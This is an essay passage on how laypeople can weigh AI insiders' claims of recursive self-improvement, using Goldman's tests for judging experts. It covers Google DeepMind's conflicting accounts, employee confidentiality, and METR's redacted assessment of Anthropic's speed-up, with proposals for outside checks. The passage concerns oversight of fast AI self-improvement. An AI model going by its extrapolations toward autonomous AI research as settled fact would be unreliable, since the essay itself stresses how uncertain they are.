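A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can watch a debate and notice whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. The test depends on each expert being able to challenge the other's evidence. Even the best-informed critic can't challenge Pachocki's internal results because they are unpublished, so Clark's mostly public evidence is better suited to this test.

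Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent, which limits what the 1,224 employees' signatures are worth. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that the thousandth follower adds nothing to what the guru has already said. He proves the point with likelihood ratios. For a chief scientist and a colleague who agrees with him, the formula is:

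combined ratio = chief's ratio × (chance she agrees if he is right ÷ chance she agrees if he is wrong)

Suppose the chief scientist's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and his colleague would repeat it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was true. Her statement then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 1.5. If she instead runs her own experiments, and would agree with him 80 per cent of the time when he was right and 40 per cent when he was wrong, her agreement has a ratio of 2 and the combined ratio is 3.

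Both sides of this dispute include experts, so credentials don't help outsiders choose between them. Kavukcuoglu's doctoral supervisor was Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and has long doubted that language models are the right route to general intelligence. A doctorate or a senior job also shows only that someone can build AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting when the systems will build themselves.

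Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may be better at picking promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but a reader should still find a company's good news less convincing than a nonprofit's, and its bad news more convincing. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, for instance when researchers who compete for funding habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. A layperson who consulted several of them would then hear the same exaggeration from each.

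He thinks an expert's track record may be the best test. Insiders' scored forecasts show a mixed record, and hardly any of the forecasts that have come due were about RSI itself.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople do badly when they try to settle a technical question themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified opinion. For RSI, the tests at least rule out simply believing whoever has seen the most, because people who have seen a great deal disagree.

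### One lab, two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved. By then AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work had risen from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the lab's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational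 investment.

In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He didn't quantify its contribution.

The two accounts may measure different things. Suppose a lab's models used to improve by 10 points a month, and that without AI's help they would now improve by only 7 because good ideas are getting harder to find. If AI supplies the other 3, the lab's chief can fairly call it a major factor in the gains, and a report can fairly find no acceleration, since the models still improve by 10 points a month. Google's algorithm-discovery system AlphaEvolve shows how useful AI can be without changing the pace much. It made one calculation in Gemini's design 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's training time by only about 1 per cent, though that saves a lot of money on a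 training run that costs billions of dollars.

Kavukcuoglu may also have seen something new. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop Gemini, and he expects their share to grow. But he attributed the recovery to decisions the lab had made by about May, five months before the safety report, so new evidence from the six weeks in between probably explains little of the difference.

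Kavukcuoglu's incentives had changed more than his evidence. A safety report is an awkward place to announce a speed-up, as it was for Anthropic, but the interview reached investors. In October they had cut the value of Google's parent company Alphabet by half a trillion dollars in one day because they disliked its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year, according to موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of the interview. Kavukcuoglu also had an internal reason to credit RSI with the recovery, because doing so credited Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had reportedly pushed the lab to put more resources into RSI.

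Google DeepMind may really be getting less out of AI than Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, which directly helps AI research, while Google has to fit Gemini into maps, email, search and phones. Or Anthropic may have picked a measure that shows AI's help more clearly. The two companies could settle this if each also calculated the other's measure.

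Different measures could explain the whole contradiction at Google DeepMind without anyone having been dishonest. The contradiction is still a problem for anyone who wants to defer to insiders. An outsider who trusted the lab completely would have concluded in October that AI wasn't noticeably accelerating its research, and might well have concluded the opposite in November.

### What insiders aren't free to say

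Outsiders hear only what insiders can and will say in public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial nonpublic information about their systems' abilities and risks, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

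The letter was about danger, but the same agreements bind an employee who thinks her company overrates its progress. To make her case, she would have to describe failed experiments, which are trade secrets, while her chief executive can release a successful result whenever he likes.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, half of them excited about recursive self-improvement and half doubtful. If one in five enthusiasts speaks publicly and one in 25 doubters does, outsiders will hear from ten enthusiasts and two doubters. They could correct for this if they knew how often each kind of researcher kept quiet, but nobody outside the company knows that.

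OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 made this problem more visible. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

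Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a colleague who was already unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably be more careful now. That makes silence from inside the company harder to interpret, because employees may have few complaints or may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs.

### Trusting insiders until the model comes out

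Insiders' testimony is informative even though it is filtered and they have much to gain. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has made a large advance, and an employee then says that it has. If, allowing for her motives, she would be twice as likely to say so if it were true than if it were false, the outsider should raise his estimate to 46 per cent. People who ignored insiders over the past few years would also have made worse forecasts, since most outsiders expected too little of AI.

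Goldman suggests an alternative to deferring to experts or ignoring them, which is to check whether their predictions come true. For example, only an astronomer can tell today whether people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson who knows no astronomy can conclude that the person knows something about the subject.

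Outsiders can check claims about an unreleased model once the company releases it, so they could believe an insider provisionally, write down exactly what she said, and score her claims at release. Suppose an outsider thinks an insider is equally likely to be a careful witness, whose claims prove true 90 per cent of the time, or a promoter, whose claims prove true half the time. If three of her claims in a row prove true, he should become about 85 per cent sure that she is careful. One false claim after that would bring him back down to 54 per cent. A promoter would lose most of the credibility she had gained with a single bad exaggeration, provided that someone had recorded her claims.

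This works only if the insider predicts something specific, such as "it will complete half of these tasks without help", because no result could disprove "the next model will amaze you". It would also be better for outsiders to choose the questions, since she could otherwise talk only about the abilities she was surest of. Companies don't release every model, and Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2. A company may also add safeguards that leave the public version less capable than the one its staff used. In some fields, the company could publish the model's work instead. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof without access to the model that found it.

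Releasing a model helps outsiders least in checking the claims that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Customers can find out how well the model writes code, but they can't tell how much it sped up the research behind its successor. Only someone with access to the company's records and staff can check that, which is the argument for giving outside evaluators such access.

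## What did outside evaluators find when they were let in?

METR, the nonprofit that had timed programmers in 2025, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal records. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Readers can see some of the evidence that Anthropic had sped up, but very little of the evidence that AI was the cause.

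### Eleven weeks with the company's records

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, or the equivalent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

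Brinsa reports that METR didn't test the unreleased models or ask to. It relied on scores supplied by Anthropic, which could turn down individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. An evaluator working this way has a good chance of noticing records that contradict each other, but could easily miss a disappointing result it isn't shown.

METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so its timeline included models the company never released. With those models included, it is very hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue this. On this question, insiders who said they had seen something the public hadn't were right.

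### How much faster?

A single benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress because its score stops rising once models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI designed an index that combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
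|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

If the index used to gain 10 points a year, a pace of 1.9 would mean it now gains 19. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include and from its assumption about how hard the tasks are.

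To see why that assumption matters, suppose a model goes from 50 right answers to 70 on a test of 100 questions. If the 20 extra questions are about equally hard, a small improvement might have been enough to solve them all. If they range from fairly hard to extremely hard, the model must have improved much more. METR thought most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up.

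METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which makes the recent rise look too steep. If the index had really been gaining 13.5 points a year instead of 10, a gain of 19 points a year would be only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. The second explanation is that other developers tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including their models could hide part of a real acceleration.

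An earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raised nearly the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks and so inflate its index scores. It also suggested the jump might be temporary, because Mythos may have used an unusually large amount of computing power. In METR's later data, newer unreleased models kept to the faster pace, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

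METR's overall figure of "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence outside the index, most of it secret, and the team did not all agree on the figure. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing what to research next is a very messy task, and AI would have to take it over for full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

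### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A company can improve its models faster by using more computing power, hiring more people, having a few good ideas, or getting help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

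That number is a judgement by people who had seen a lot of evidence, not a calculation that others could repeat. METR called it substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) summed up the published case by saying METR had cited no decisive evidence.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. Suppose progress doubled from 10 points a year to 20. AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points, and without it the company would still gain 12 points a year. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. METR's stated uncertainty also allows for a factor of about 1.13, if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounted for half of the increase, or about 2.1, if progress had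 tripled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase.

People have sped up AI before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies had been selling such models for about a year by October 2025, so they don't obviously explain a change that began then. But a newer invention of the same kind could have caused some of that change, and outsiders would have no way of knowing, because a company would keep it a trade secret.

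### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR kept sole control over its methods and conclusions and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

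Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By Brinsa's account, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This is a reasonable argument from a company that fears a race, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the race. But a company hiding disappointing results would give the same reason, so the redactions are weak evidence either way. Unlike a company that simply pleads trade secrets, Anthropic let METR see the material it redacted.

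METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them.

The redactions seem to matter most for one of METR's most important findings, that it saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize had pointed to such bottlenecks in objecting to Anthropic's June essay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers who share Barnett's doubts can see that METR disagrees but not why.

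Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

### Can readers trust METR?

METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. Anthropic did give METR free tokens for using its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

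Access is probably a bigger temptation than the tokens, because METR's work depends on invitations and an evaluator that embarrasses its host may not be invited back. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, which raised questions about how independent such oversight could be. Dario Amodei had also named METR as a suitable evaluator in his September essay, while the assessment was under way.

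METR's funding may also affect its views. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. People rarely fund efforts to track something they consider imaginary, and receiving the money gives METR some reason to consider self-improvement important. METR also began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a group concerned with AI risk, so, like the AI companies, it may attract people who already take fast progress seriously.

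METR's record is the best evidence against these suspicions. It published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down, an unwelcome result for companies that sell coding tools. In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. In November it said that the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a criticism that was probably unwelcome so soon before Anthropic's flotation. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

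None of this prevents a company from showing METR a flattering selection of records. Faking eleven weeks of data and fifteen interviews would be difficult, but a company could mislead METR without faking anything by declining requests that would reveal unfavorable evidence. METR got wider access than it expected, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

### What a doubling says about belief

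METR's assessment is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic made up its acceleration. Suppose METR would report roughly a doubling with probability 0.6 if Anthropic's account were broadly true, and with probability 0.05 if the company had invented it. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which would raise the probability that the account is true from 50 to 92 per cent. A reader who distrusts METR should use a lower ratio, but only a great deal of distrust would bring it close to 1.

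Sceptics who never accused Anthropic of inventing anything have less to concede. A true claim can still be a sales pitch, and AP reported on the assessment while the company was preparing what could be the biggest share offering ever. Investors may have found an outside evaluator's estimate more persuasive than anything in Anthropic's own video. METR's result also doesn't excuse the eightfold figure at the top of the June essay.

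Motivated reasoning and selection also remain possible explanations, because the beliefs they would explain go well beyond what METR measured. Anthropic's staff might be right that their models are improving twice as fast and still be far too confident that AI will soon build a successor alone. When polled, they estimated on average that their own productivity had risen twelvefold, which shows how large an estimate can seem natural inside a company whose progress has doubled.

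Cotra thinks the twelvefold figure may be about right. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on compute multipliers, which are discoveries that get more capability from the same computing power. If only the multipliers are arriving faster, they must arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

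Her ten is close to the staff's twelve, but the match depends on her assumptions. Under Redwood Research's formula, the same doubling takes only a 5.3-fold gain, because the formula gives extra labour slightly more effect and doesn't account for easy discoveries running out. Both calculations also start from METR's estimate, so if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, neither would produce a number anywhere near twelve.

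Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with faster research producing better AI and better AI speeding up research. Under what she calls a naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and found it plausible that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

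METR took the possibility of compounding seriously, but wrote that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Such reports are the most susceptible to hope, fear and office culture because they concern what the models will do next. Extrapolating from one year's doubling to a research lab without people also requires assuming that AI will take over the remaining jobs as easily as it did the well-specified ones.

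The result should still raise a doubter's estimate somewhat. Suppose METR was 70 per cent likely to find a doubling in 2026 if full RSI is coming by the end of 2028, and 40 per cent likely to find one if it isn't. A doubter who had put the chance of RSI by then at 30 per cent should now put it at 43 per cent. That is a big change for a single report, though still below the 60 per cent that Clark gave in May, six months before METR published.

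### Measures that outsiders could check

Much of what METR learned could be made public without revealing how Anthropic builds its models. Companies could regularly publish the scores of their unreleased models and the date most staff began using each one. METR's report already includes some of this information for Anthropic. If an outside group ran the tests with questions the company had never seen, nobody would need to wonder whether the company had tuned its models to its own benchmarks.

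A second useful figure would be the computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that halved every four months instead of every eight, the company's methods would be improving twice as fast, whatever it spent on chips. Publishing the figure would show rivals how good the methods were, which companies may not like, but wouldn't reveal the methods themselves.

Neither measure would show how much of the improvement came from AI. To find out, a company could run an experiment like METR's trials, randomly assigning the newest model to some research projects. METR's second trial ran into trouble because programmers refused to work without AI, but a lab could avoid this by giving the comparison group last year's model. It could then compare how many useful discoveries each group made with the same computing power. Researchers could also record how they spend their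 time, so that a large gain in coding speed isn't mistaken for an equal gain in everything else.

Surveys will remain the easiest way to gather information, and in May METR recommended that Anthropic improve them by asking more people, rewording the questions and offering finer-grained answer choices. It also wanted the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

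Messy work is harder to measure, but companies could do it by letting AI choose the next experiment in some projects and people choose it in others, then asking outside researchers to judge the results without knowing who had chosen. A steady rise in AI's results would be much better evidence about full RSI than another rise in benchmark scores.

Some evidence will stay secret whatever companies publish. Anthropic could show it to a second team of evaluators, with different donors and different expectations about AI, under the same rules METR accepted. If that team also arrived at about 80 per cent before hearing METR's reasons, readers could have far more confidence in the figure than in one group's guess.
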